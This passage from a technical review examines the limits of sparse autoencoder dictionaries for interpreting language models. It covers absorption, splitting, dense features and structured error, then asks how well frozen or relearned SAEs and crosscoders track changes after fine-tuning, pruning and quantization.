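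A dictionary can also merge several narrow features into one broad one. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of features, such as kinds of fruit, with k members active at once. Suppose each member has a distinct part of length α and the loss includes a penalty of λ per active atom. Separate atoms then add kλ to the loss, while a single shared atom adds λ plus kα² in reconstruction error. The shared atom gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). In synthetic data, this formula predicted the switch to a shared atom to within 15 percent in all 30 settings.

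One response is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds conditions on both the activity and the reconstruction of parent and child atoms. The resulting SAE learned many more hierarchical pairs than existing SAEs did and performed about as well on several standard benchmarks. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites work in which an encoder based on matching pursuit captured hierarchical structure that ordinary SAEs missed.

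Fine-tuning probably makes absorption more harmful, because an absorbed dictionary depends on which features occur together. Suppose an update makes a₂ appear alone. With non-negative coefficients, the best code in the alternative dictionary gives b a coefficient of 0.71. This reconstruction misses half of a₂'s squared length and wrongly includes some of a₁. A dictionary relearned after the update could contain a₂, whose cosine with b is 0.71. The atom would then seem to have moved even though the network's directions had stayed the same.

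That is an inference, but there is related evidence. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* checked its condition on a GPT-2 SAE and found no violations among 14 million pairs of atoms on text like the training data. Violations appeared on code and on French and German Wikipedia, and became more common as the SAE was applied to layers further from its own. For example, an atom for French loan words fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever an atom for "as" or "like" was. These tests changed the text or the layer, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights, but the same check could test a frozen dictionary after an update and would take little compute.

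### Splitting has no natural end

Larger SAEs often split a feature into several narrower atoms. Chanin and colleagues found one atom for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. This splitting does little harm by itself, because both atoms are easy to find and a probe can combine them.

It does mean that we cannot learn the true number of atoms from the loss, though most of the uniqueness theorems assume it is known. If an activation uses two atoms with coefficients z₁ and z₂, a single new atom along z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ reconstructs it equally well. The new coefficient is the length of that sum, which is at most z₁ + z₂. With enough atoms, one optimal dictionary under the ReLU penalty therefore has an atom for every data point, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows. Splitting goes furthest where it reduces the loss most, so a dictionary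 relearned after training on legal text would probably divide legal concepts more finely. Some of its unmatched atoms would be new divisions of old features, though this too is an inference.

### The wrong number of active atoms

The theorems assume that the learned codes are at least as dense as the true ones. If an SAE can use only fewer atoms per input than the true code does, mixing features improves its reconstruction. Suppose 40 percent of inputs are a₁, 40 percent are a₂ and 20 percent are a₁ + a₂, with a₁ and a₂ perpendicular and of unit length, and the SAE has two atoms but can use only one at a time. The true dictionary has an average squared error of 0.20. The best dictionary keeps one atom unchanged and turns the other 22.5 degrees towards it, which lowers the error to 0.12.

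*Sparse but Wrong* found the same effect in trained SAEs. In a toy model with five perpendicular features, two were active on average, and one feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average of two active atoms learned the true features. When the average was 1.8, an SAE that started at the true dictionary moved away from it during training and mixed the correlated feature into the atoms for the other four. With negative correlations, it mixed in the negative of that feature.

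In a larger model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active atoms had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Choosing the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error would therefore reject the correct one. The SAE also learned mixtures when allowed 18 active atoms, but many of its atoms remained correct, whereas the limit of five affected every atom.

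A similar problem arises when an SAE has fewer atoms than there are features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that such an SAE merges correlated features, and that narrower SAEs do this more.

The right number of active atoms for a language model is unknown, but it can be estimated. *Sparse but Wrong* measures how strongly atoms project onto arbitrary activations, because an atom that mixes many features will overlap with many inputs. In SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this projection rose sharply when fewer than about 200 atoms were active. Probes limited to a few atoms also performed best near 200, but many published SAEs use fewer than 100. Using more active atoms reduces stability, however, since Huang and colleagues found that narrow TopK gaps become more common as k grows.

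If fine-tuning makes more features active at once, a fixed k that was adequate before may become too small. Even if that number stays the same, new correlations between features would change which ones a relearned dictionary mixes. These are inferences, but they are a reason to recheck the best k on the updated network before attributing a change in the atoms to fine-tuning.

### Features that are not single directions

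Every theorem assumes that a feature has one fixed direction and only its coefficient varies. *Sparse but Wrong* cites work by Engels and colleagues showing that language models represent some concepts as circles. If a circular feature has a few separate values, such as the seven days of the week, a dictionary with one atom per value can reconstruct it using one active atom at a time, but no finite dictionary can do this for a continuous circle.

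Suppose eight atoms at equal angles describe a continuous circle, with one active at a time. The reconstruction error is about 5 percent of the variance on average. Rotating all eight atoms by the same angle doesn't change this error, so the data cannot determine the atoms, and those from two training runs could differ by up to 22.5 degrees. Allowing two active atoms makes the reconstruction exact, but the atoms can still be rotated without changing the error. Each atom also has its exact opposite in the dictionary, so the spark is 2, which is too small for the uniqueness theorem to apply even at k = 1.

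The plane can still be identifiable, so a comparison between dictionaries could match planes where it cannot match atoms. Matching planes requires knowing which atoms belong together, and an SAE does not provide this. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, argue that each type of SAE is biased towards concepts that fit its built-in assumptions, and that new designs should account for the geometry of concepts.

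There's no obvious reason for fine-tuning to make features more circular. But if retraining resulted in a different rotation, the atoms would change even though the circle had not.

### Features that are active on most inputs

If a feature a₀ is active on every input, it belongs to every support. The supports containing any other atom then have a₀ in common, so Garfinkle and Hillar's condition fails for every atom except a₀. The reason is visible with two atoms:

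z₀a₀ + z₁a₁ = (z₀ − cz₁)a₀ + z₁(a₁ + ca₀).

For any number c, the second dictionary reconstructs the same activations with the same number of atoms. Requiring the coefficients to be non-negative limits c but does not generally force it to be zero.

Many real features are far from sparse, though few are active on every input. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* describes a study of Gemma 2 by Sun and colleagues, who found SAE atoms that were active on 10 to 50 percent of inputs. These atoms formed opposite pairs, which disappeared when the SAE allowed negative coefficients.

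The theory explains both the pairs and the upper limit of 50 percent. When data vary along a single line, the ReLU penalty is proportional to the average distance from the offset b, which is smallest when b is the median. If the feature is at its lowest value more than half the time, the median is that value, and one atom is enough. Otherwise the data extend to both sides of the median, and the SAE needs one atom for each side, each active at most half the time.

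Narrow fine-tuning data could make this problem much worse. A feature for legal text may be rare in general text but active on almost every token of a legal data set. A dictionary relearned only on that data could add some of the legal direction to every other atom. This is an inference from the formula. Including general text in the training data should largely prevent the problem. A shift in a dense feature's median would have a milder effect, changing the pair's codes but not its directions.

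### Error with structure

The reconstruction error of real SAEs is far larger than the theorems allow, and it has structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of this error. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows structured error if it is small enough, but results that assume the error is independent random noise don't cover it.

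Features missing from the dictionary are one likely source of structure in the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives which features can remain in the error at a minimum of the loss. A feature can be left out if it varies widely while each atom is inactive, and a larger penalty λ makes it easier to leave out. A feature that appears only when some atom is active cannot be left out, because training adds part of its direction to that atom.

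Suppose a dictionary has an atom for dogs but none for labradors. The two features are perpendicular and equally strong, and a fifth of the dogs are labradors. Ignoring the penalty and the offset, the best atom for dogs leans 13 degrees towards the labrador direction. If half of the dogs are labradors, it leans 32 degrees. An update that raised the share of labradors from a fifth to half could therefore move a relearned atom by 18 degrees without changing the network's directions for dogs or labradors. This effect is likely wherever an SAE lacks atoms for narrow features and fine-tuning changes how often they occur.

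### What the SAE loss guarantees

Most of these failures already affect ideal dictionary learning. Recent theory examines SAEs directly, including their encoders. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses an SAE without a sparsity penalty or offsets, whose encoder and decoder share the same weights. If the overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true dictionary minimises the loss. The codes can still be wrong:

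| True atoms | True code | Code from the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) | (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) |
| Three in a plane, 120 degrees apart | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

In the first case, the second feature is the strongest but appears weaker than the first. No encoder could fix this from the activation alone, because the two opposite atoms mostly cancel. In the second case, the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) would reconstruct the activation exactly, so part of the loss comes from the encoder. These errors disappear when only one feature is active at a time, which is why the paper's general guarantee of full recovery holds only in the limit of extreme sparsity. For less sparse data, the paper proposes giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more features, which made the learned features more interpretable in its experiments.

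Even exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary doesn't guarantee recovery of the codes. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, derives upper and lower bounds on the error in the codes. The upper bound depends on the dictionary's coherence and the sparsity of the codes. The lower bound comes from unstable interaction between the encoder and decoder, and a penalty on inconsistent codes reduced this instability in practice. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that finding a feature's direction doesn't in general imply finding when it is active, or vice versa. If fine-tuning makes more features active together, codes could get worse even under a frozen dictionary that is still correct, though neither paper's result concerns fine-tuning.

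*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs together with related methods that predict one layer from another or describe several layers at once. It approximates the loss by summing the errors on each feature alone. If n features are each active at most a fraction p of the time, the approximation is off by at most (np)² times the largest squared error. The paper's theorem requires np to be at most 1, so on average no more than one feature is active at a time. With an average of 40 active features, the same formula would give a bound of 1,600 times the largest squared error, which is too loose to be informative.

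In this setting, an SAE can reach zero reconstruction loss without finding any true feature. For example, suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has atoms at −45, 45 and 135 degrees. With a ReLU encoder that uses the same directions, it reconstructs each feature exactly from two atoms, though every SAE atom is 45 degrees from the nearest true one. The analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty, which would disfavor this solution because its coefficients sum to 1.41 for each feature, compared with 1 for the true code. A TopK constraint would rule it out with k = 1 but not with k = 2.

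Training can also stall at a bad solution. Tang and colleagues give an example in which one atom represents the midpoint of two perpendicular features and a second atom is inactive. This is a partial minimum, meaning that no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the loss. They prove that partial minima exist for every grouping of features that an encoder can produce with one atom per group, if at least one group has two or more features. Some of these groupings match absorption, such as when one breed of dog has its own atom and the other breeds share another. Training that changes the encoder and decoder together may still escape a partial minimum. On Llama 3.1 8B, resetting inactive atoms lowered the final loss, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that the atoms were more accurate.

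Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs failed to recover known features from synthetic data, and that simple baselines matched fully trained SAEs in its tests on real activations. But results on synthetic data depend heavily on the set-up. Tang and colleagues' benchmark had 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about ten active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered 85 percent of these features with a cosine similarity above 0.95, while ReLU SAEs recovered none. Choi and colleagues, however, found that ReLU SAEs recovered 3,072 features almost perfectly.

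As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which holds some atoms close to directions that are already known. It raised TopK's recovery of the unanchored features from 85 to 88 percent. After fine-tuning, the old atoms could serve as anchors for a relearned dictionary. This might remove some arbitrary differences between the two dictionaries, but it would also bias the comparison towards finding that the atoms had survived.

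## Does a dictionary trained before fine-tuning still work afterwards?

A frozen SAE usually reconstructs a fine-tuned model's activations nearly as well as the original model's, but its codes for the same text can change a lot. This is consistent with the theory, since reconstruction tolerates much larger changes than codes do. Researchers disagree about what the changed codes mean.

### Reconstruction after chat training

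Researchers first tested this in 2024 on base models and the chat models fine-tuned from them. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, then replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The chat model predicted text about as well with the base model's SAE as with one trained on its own activations. On Gemma v1 2B the SAEs did not transfer, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's weights far more than usual. The SAEs also failed on activations with unusually large norms, which occurred on fewer than 1 percent of tokens, mostly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks. The errors there spread to later tokens, so the researchers left these activations out of most of their averages.

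Preserving a model's predictions is also a fairly easy test to pass. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes SAEs whose decoder directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training. These SAEs matched fully trained ones on prediction loss, even though in one comparison they explained only 27 to 43 percent of the variance, while the fully trained SAEs explained 81 percent.

Galichin and colleagues measured FVU instead, and separated the effect of changing the network from the effect of changing the text it reads. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 atoms at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching the base model's input from web text to chats raised the FVU by about 5 percent. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent, so most of the increase came from the text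 rather than from fine-tuning. SAEs trained on the chat models themselves did about 9 percent better than those trained on the base models, with a quarter as much training data. The Qwen SAEs got hardly any worse in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in the Qwen base models' training data.

They do not specify whether these percentages are relative increases or percentage points. If an SAE starts with an FVU of 0.20, a 3 percent rise could mean 0.206 or 0.23. A rise to 0.23 could hide a serious failure on some tokens. If the whole rise came from 15 percent of the tokens, and those tokens had average variance, the SAE would miss an additional 20 percent of their variance.

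### Reconstruction after pruning

Borobia and colleagues applied published SAEs to pruned models. The table shows their results with half of the weights removed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 64 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Pruning | Perplexity | FVU of the frozen SAE | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
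| Gemma 3 1B | None | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude | Over 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 410 | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 904 | 0.373 | 111.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude | 303,290 | 0.533 | 57.9 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable on Wanda-pruned models up to 50 percent sparsity. For Gemma 3 1B, this is true only of reconstruction. The pruned model has a perplexity of 34,020, so it no longer works as a language model and there is no reason to interpret it. Wanda damaged Gemma 2 2B much less, but its SAE's reconstruction worsened far more. In these experiments, a low FVU didn't indicate that the network was still computing anything useful.

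One reason may be that a single direction can dominate the FVU. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of language models lies along one direction. If that share is 95 percent both before and after pruning, and the SAE reconstructs that direction perfectly, then an FVU of 0.011 means the SAE misses 22 percent of the remaining variance, and an FVU of 0.024 means it misses 48 percent.

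Borobia and colleagues' own SAEs give some support to this explanation. The team trained them on activations rescaled so that every dimension had the same variance and none could dominate. On unpruned Gemma 3 1B, these SAEs had an FVU of 0.367 with 64 active atoms, compared with 0.011 for the published SAE with about 11. The team's SAEs also had little training data, which must account for some of the difference. Anyone testing a frozen SAE can avoid the problem by removing the dominant direction from the activations and their reconstructions before computing the FVU.

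A frozen SAE's FVU is also easier to judge when compared with the FVU of a new SAE trained on the changed model. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) makes this comparison for Gemma 2 2B after Wanda pruning removed half of its weights. In the residual stream at layer 12, the old SAE had an FVU of 0.133 and the new one 0.117. The gap was larger for the MLP output, at 0.369 against 0.250. The residual stream may be easier to reconstruct because it also carries the token embeddings and the outputs of all earlier layers.

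The old SAE was still better than the new one in some respects. Inserting the new SAE's reconstructions into the residual stream raised the model's prediction loss by 0.17, compared with 0.11 for the old SAE's. The old SAE was also much better at separating attributes such as a city's country and its language in the MLP output. A new SAE's performance is therefore not a reliable upper limit on how well an SAE can describe the changed model.

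### Repairing an old SAE

When a frozen SAE does fail, a little more training may restore its reconstruction. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers continued training the Mistral-7B base model's SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model. It then reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million, and used fewer active atoms. This test included the activations with unusually large norms, so the extra training had fixed the main failure.

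The researchers did not check whether the atoms kept their meanings. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that reconstruction quality levels off long before the atoms stop changing, so retraining on 5 million activations probably leaves most atoms close to where they started. That helps anyone who wants to keep the old labels, but it also makes the repaired dictionary poor evidence that the network's own directions stayed in place.

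Gupte and colleagues tried a method that requires no training. They pruned the old SAE along with the model, setting a quarter of the SAE's weights to zero. In the residual stream, this gave the same FVU as leaving the SAE unchanged, while removing half of its weights raised the FVU from 0.133 to 0.172. Pruning can make the SAE smaller, but in this test it did not improve the SAE's fit to the pruned model.

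### How far the codes move

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* compares both activations and codes before and after fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, and the SAEs came from that same model, so the experiment measures the effect of a further round of training. The paper describes the activations as nearly undisturbed because their average cosine with the originals never fell below 0.960. But a cosine of 0.960 is the 28 percent shift mentioned earlier. If h and h′ have the same length, then

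‖h′ − h‖² = 2‖h‖²(1 − cos),

so the shift relative to that length is √(2 − 2cos). The formula turns an average cosine into a root-mean-square shift, and it applies to codes too.

The table uses the paper's final cosines, with codes from SAEs with 262,144 atoms. MultiNLI is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and WildJailbreak trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

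| Training data | Layer | Activation cosine | Activation shift | Code cosine | Code shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 7 | 0.996 | 9% | 0.874 | 50% | 5.6 |
| MultiNLI | 22 | 0.960 | 28% | 0.557 | 94% | 3.3 |
| GSM8K | 7 | 0.996 | 9% | 0.894 | 46% | 5.1 |
| GSM8K | 22 | 0.968 | 25% | 0.708 | 76% | 3.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 7 | 0.998 | 6% | 0.898 | 45% | 7.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 22 | 0.980 | 20% | 0.707 | 77% | 3.8 |
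| Tool calling | 7 | 0.999 | 4% | 0.949 | 32% | 7.1 |
| Tool calling | 22 | 0.976 | 22% | 0.873 | 50% | 2.3 |

In most rows, the codes shift about three to six times as much as the activations, with each shift measured relative to the vector's own length. The largest possible code shift is 141 percent, because the coefficients cannot be negative. The ratios at layer 7 are rough, because rounding matters when a cosine is this close to 1.

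Much of the movement happened early. After 400 of the 2,000 MultiNLI examples, the activations at layer 22 had shifted by 24 percent and the codes by 72 percent. The tool-calling model was trained on only 50 examples. The learning rate also matters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tracked the distance between old and new codes while fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, and found that low learning rates kept it down.

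Galichin and colleagues found low support overlaps, between 0.1 and 0.5, but they measured them only on tokens where the cosine between the base and chat activations was below 0.9. A similar conversion turns this into a shift of at least 45 percent. Only 13 to 17 percent of tokens met this condition, depending on the layer, and the overlap on the rest was probably higher.

Codes also change readily without any update to the network. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the atoms active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after one to five adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Adding the adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of the original atoms, even though the phrase still described a shovel. An overlap of one half after fine-tuning therefore indicates a change about as large as a few extra words can cause.

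### Why codes move further than activations

If the atoms were perpendicular and the codes exact, a code and its activation would always move by the same distance. The ratio would then be about 1 even if the network used its old atoms in very different amounts, so a change in use can't by itself explain the ratios in the table. Atoms that point in similar directions, reconstruction error, and the jumps that JumpReLU coefficients make at their thresholds can all raise the ratio.

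There is also a simpler possibility. Suppose every activation contains the same constant vector, which fine-tuning leaves alone, and this vector accounts for a share p of the squared length. The SAE can store it in the offset b, so the codes describe only what is left. Measured against the length of that remainder, the shift is larger by a factor of

1/√(1 − p).

With p = 0.91, a 28 percent shift in the activations is a 94 percent shift in the part that the codes describe, matching the MultiNLI row for layer 22. With p = 0.97, a 9 percent shift becomes about 50 percent, as at layer 7. These values of p are high, and the real ones may be lower. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* takes the cosine of the raw activations, which doesn't settle the question. Subtracting b from both activations before taking the cosine would settle it with little extra computation.

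The answer would affect the paper's main argument, that the activations look stable but have changed a lot in a way that only the SAE reveals. If a constant vector produced most of the ratio, the activations were less stable than they looked, and the SAE only removed the vector that made them look stable.

### New uses or crossed thresholds?

Even if the ratio has a mundane explanation, the codes did change, and there are two main accounts of why. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly puts existing features to new uses, so an old atom becomes active in contexts where it used to be inactive. The alternative is that fine-tuning shifts activations in ways that have little to do with most atoms, but the shift turns atoms near their thresholds on or off. Atoms with new uses need new labels, while atoms that keep crossing their thresholds need a monitor that doesn't depend on whether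 they are on or off.

Galichin and colleagues support their account with a second measurement on the tokens that diverged most. They divided the frozen SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. An SAE that returned the base activation would score 1. The frozen SAEs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so they captured a good part of the change.

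This is some evidence against a purely random shift, which should be harder to reconstruct with a sparse code. In Gemma 2 2B, the 100 active atoms span only 100 of 2,304 dimensions, and they must also represent everything that stayed the same. But choosing tokens with large shifts increases the denominator, which lowers the score. It also lowers the support overlap under either account. Galichin and colleagues did not measure the effect of a random shift of the same size.

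In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and compared the codes from a frozen SAE with 28,672 atoms before and after. The 100 atoms that changed most accounted for 25 percent of the total change, and on average each changed almost a hundred times as much as the other atoms did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly affects a small subset of atoms, but the other 75 percent of the change was spread over the rest of the dictionary. A few atoms may take on new uses while many others shift slightly.

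They also found that setting the most changed atoms to zero quickly lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics, while zeroing random atoms did not. This links the changed atoms to the task, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning changed their role. The atoms that change most on mathematical text are probably also among the most active on that text, and zeroing very active atoms would lower accuracy even if fine-tuning had not changed them. A fairer comparison would zero atoms that were equally active but had hardly changed.

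Zhang and colleagues also showed that such changes do not require new weights. They put worked solutions from the same data set into the original model's prompt and recorded which atoms changed. Of the 100 atoms that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most, whereas two random sets would typically share none. The overlap was 62 for a programming data set and 57 for one about health. These atoms apparently respond to the task whether the model is fine-tuned on it or prompted with examples, which fits the first account better than the second. It would help to know how many of them vary a lot on any text.

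*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* tests for flips directly. It takes the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, adds a typical shift along each one to the original activations, and records which atoms switch on or off. Of the ten atoms that flipped most often at layer 22 after MultiNLI training, four concerned computer code, although the task involves none. The paper interprets this as collateral disruption. A shift that pushes atoms across their thresholds would also be expected to flip unrelated atoms, but ten atoms is a tiny sample.

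For WildJailbreak, the same test gave 30 flipped atoms at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. These counts reflect three directions that cause unusually many flips at layer 7 and one at layer 22, because the method selects ten atoms for each such direction. They don't measure how many atoms fine-tuning disrupted, so they don't support the paper's claim that safety training mainly disrupts early layers. The codes themselves moved more at layer 22 (77 percent) than at layer 7 (45 percent).

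### What happens without a training goal

The best evidence for the threshold account comes from quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Quantization has no training objective, so we wouldn't expect it to give an atom a new use. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B and encoded the same 500,000 tokens with a frozen SAE before and after. For each of 7,144 regularly active atoms, Duan computed the correlation between the old and new coefficients, and counted the atom as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

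| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Surviving atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At six bits the model predicts text about as well as before, but almost half of the atoms fall short of the threshold. The threshold is fairly lenient, because a correlation of 0.9 allows a typical difference of 45 percent of the coefficient's standard deviation. This follows from the earlier formula, since a correlation is the cosine between two sets of coefficients measured from their means. No atom's correlation fell below 0.5, however, so the coefficients became noisier but all kept some of their old pattern.

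When Duan divided the atoms into four groups by their highest coefficient, 5 percent survived in the weakest group and 92 percent in the strongest. Removing the smallest 16 percent of the weights harmed the model's predictions about as much as six-bit rounding did, and it damaged the atoms in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Rounding and pruning change the weights in different ways, so how easily an atom is disturbed seems to depend largely on the atom itself.

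Bolik and colleagues found a similar pattern with adjectives. They took the atoms that switched off on the noun but had been active in an earlier layer, and checked the encoder's values for them before the zeroing rule was applied. About 80 percent were close to zero and only a few were strongly negative, so the added words had mostly weakened these atoms rather than opposed them. But a feature that is no longer present would also have a value near zero, so this result alone cannot separate the two accounts.

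Atoms near their thresholds can't easily explain the largest changes in the fine-tuned models. For MultiNLI at layer 22, the cosine similarity between the old and new codes was 0.557. If the codes have the same length and only atoms near their thresholds changed, those atoms must have held at least 44 percent of the code's squared length. That is possible if most coefficients are barely above their thresholds, but unlikely if a few strong atoms dominate the code. Threshold crossings probably account for many of the atoms that switch on or off, but something else probably accounts for much of the distance between the old and new codes.

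### A control with random shifts

A direct way to separate the accounts is to compare how much the codes change under fine-tuning with how much they change under a random shift of the same size. For each token, fine-tuning shifts the activation from h to h′, a difference of v = h′ − h. The random shift is made by adding a random vector with the same norm as v to h, and the result is encoded with the frozen SAE.

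The choice of random vector matters. A shift in a random direction hardly changes the encoder's values, as with the TopK margins, so almost any fine-tuning would look targeted by comparison.

A better control would replace each token's shift with one from a different token, rescaled to the original length. This keeps the typical directions of the shifts but breaks their connection to the content of the text. If the swapped shifts lowered the support overlap as much as the real ones, threshold crossings would be enough to explain the low overlap. If the real shifts instead changed a few atoms by large amounts, and changed the same atoms on similar texts, the network would be using those atoms differently. Swapping would not remove a shift common to all tokens, so that shift should be subtracted first and tested separately.

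No published experiment on a fine-tuned model appears to include such a control. The closest is by Bolik and colleagues, who used an unchanged model. They compared the effect of adjectives with that of random shifts along the SAE's own atoms, and concluded that this kind of interference explains some but not all of the lost atoms.

As another control, one could quantize the original model's weights until its activations had moved as far as the fine-tuned model's, then compare which atoms changed in each. Atoms that changed under both would probably be fragile, while those that changed only under fine-tuning would be the best candidates for new labels. Duan did not match the size of the activation shifts in this way, so the survival rates in the table can't be compared directly with the code shifts from fine-tuning.

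## Does fine-tuning add new atoms or move old ones?

A frozen dictionary can show that the codes changed, but it has no atom for anything the network learned during fine-tuning. To find new atoms, researchers have to train a dictionary on the changed network and work out which of its atoms correspond to old ones. When two SAEs are trained separately, more than half of their atoms can lack a match, even if both were trained on the same network. Most methods therefore match atoms during training.

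### One code for two networks

A crosscoder is an SAE that describes two networks with a single set of codes. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, used one to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The encoder reads the activations h and h′ that the same text produces in the old and new networks, and returns one code z. Each network has its own decoder:

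h ≈ Az + b and h′ ≈ A′z + b′.

Atom i has an old version aᵢ and a new version a′ᵢ. They count as the same atom because they share a coefficient, whatever directions they point in. The training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ · Σ zᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖a′ᵢ‖).

We compare each atom's length in the old and new networks, so the atoms are not scaled to length one here. If ‖a′ᵢ‖/(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖a′ᵢ‖) is close to 0.5, both networks use the atom. If it is near 1, the atom is specific to the new network, and if it is near 0, the atom is specific to the old one.

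This way of matching still works when fine-tuning rotates all atoms together, since A′ = UA fits with unchanged codes and every atom stays shared. It can fail when fine-tuning makes an old atom active on new inputs, because one coefficient can't describe both networks on those inputs. The crosscoder can then fit the data with an extra atom whose old version has length zero, which labels an old direction as new.

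Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million atoms on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The atoms fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with 4,000 to 5,000 atoms in each model-specific group. Almost all the shared atoms pointed the same way in both models. For a few thousand shared atoms, the two directions had little or even negative correlation, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. They could not readily interpret most of the model-specific atoms.

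### Shared atoms that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the penalty on atom lengths can produce false new atoms in two ways.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and strength s in the base model, and no other atom interferes. Minimising the loss gives a reconstructed strength of 1 − λ/2 in the chat model and max(s − λ/2, 0) in the base model. With λ = 0.4 and s = 0.15, the base version of the atom has length zero even though the base model represents the feature.

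The second is decoupling, where a feature shared by both models is split into two atoms, one for each model. If both models represent the feature in the same direction with strength α, a single shared atom adds 2λα to the loss, and two separate atoms add λα each. The reconstruction is also the same, so the loss does not rule out the misleading split. BatchTopK does rule it out when atoms are scarce, because it counts active atoms and the split uses two instead of one.

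Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 atoms and about 100 active at a time. They label an atom chat-only if its base version is at most a fifth as long as its chat version.

| Label | Length penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

To check the labels, they scaled each chat-only atom's contribution to the chat reconstruction to best fit the base model's reconstruction error and, separately, the base reconstruction. They then compared each scaling factor with the corresponding factor for the chat model. A relatively large factor for the base error indicates shrinkage, and a relatively large factor for the base reconstruction indicates decoupling. Most of the 3,176 atoms failed this check, while most of the 134 passed.

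The crosscoder with the length penalty also contained 109 pairs in which a base-only atom and a chat-only atom had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60 percent of these pairs were active mainly on different inputs. In those cases, the chat model apparently reuses a direction from the base model in different contexts, even though the atoms are labeled as if one had been lost and the other added.

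The count of 134 may be too low, because BatchTopK is biased towards shared atoms. It ranks an atom that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model above one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 BatchTopK atoms weighted most heavily towards the chat model with the 3,176 from the other crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK atoms passed the check at every threshold.

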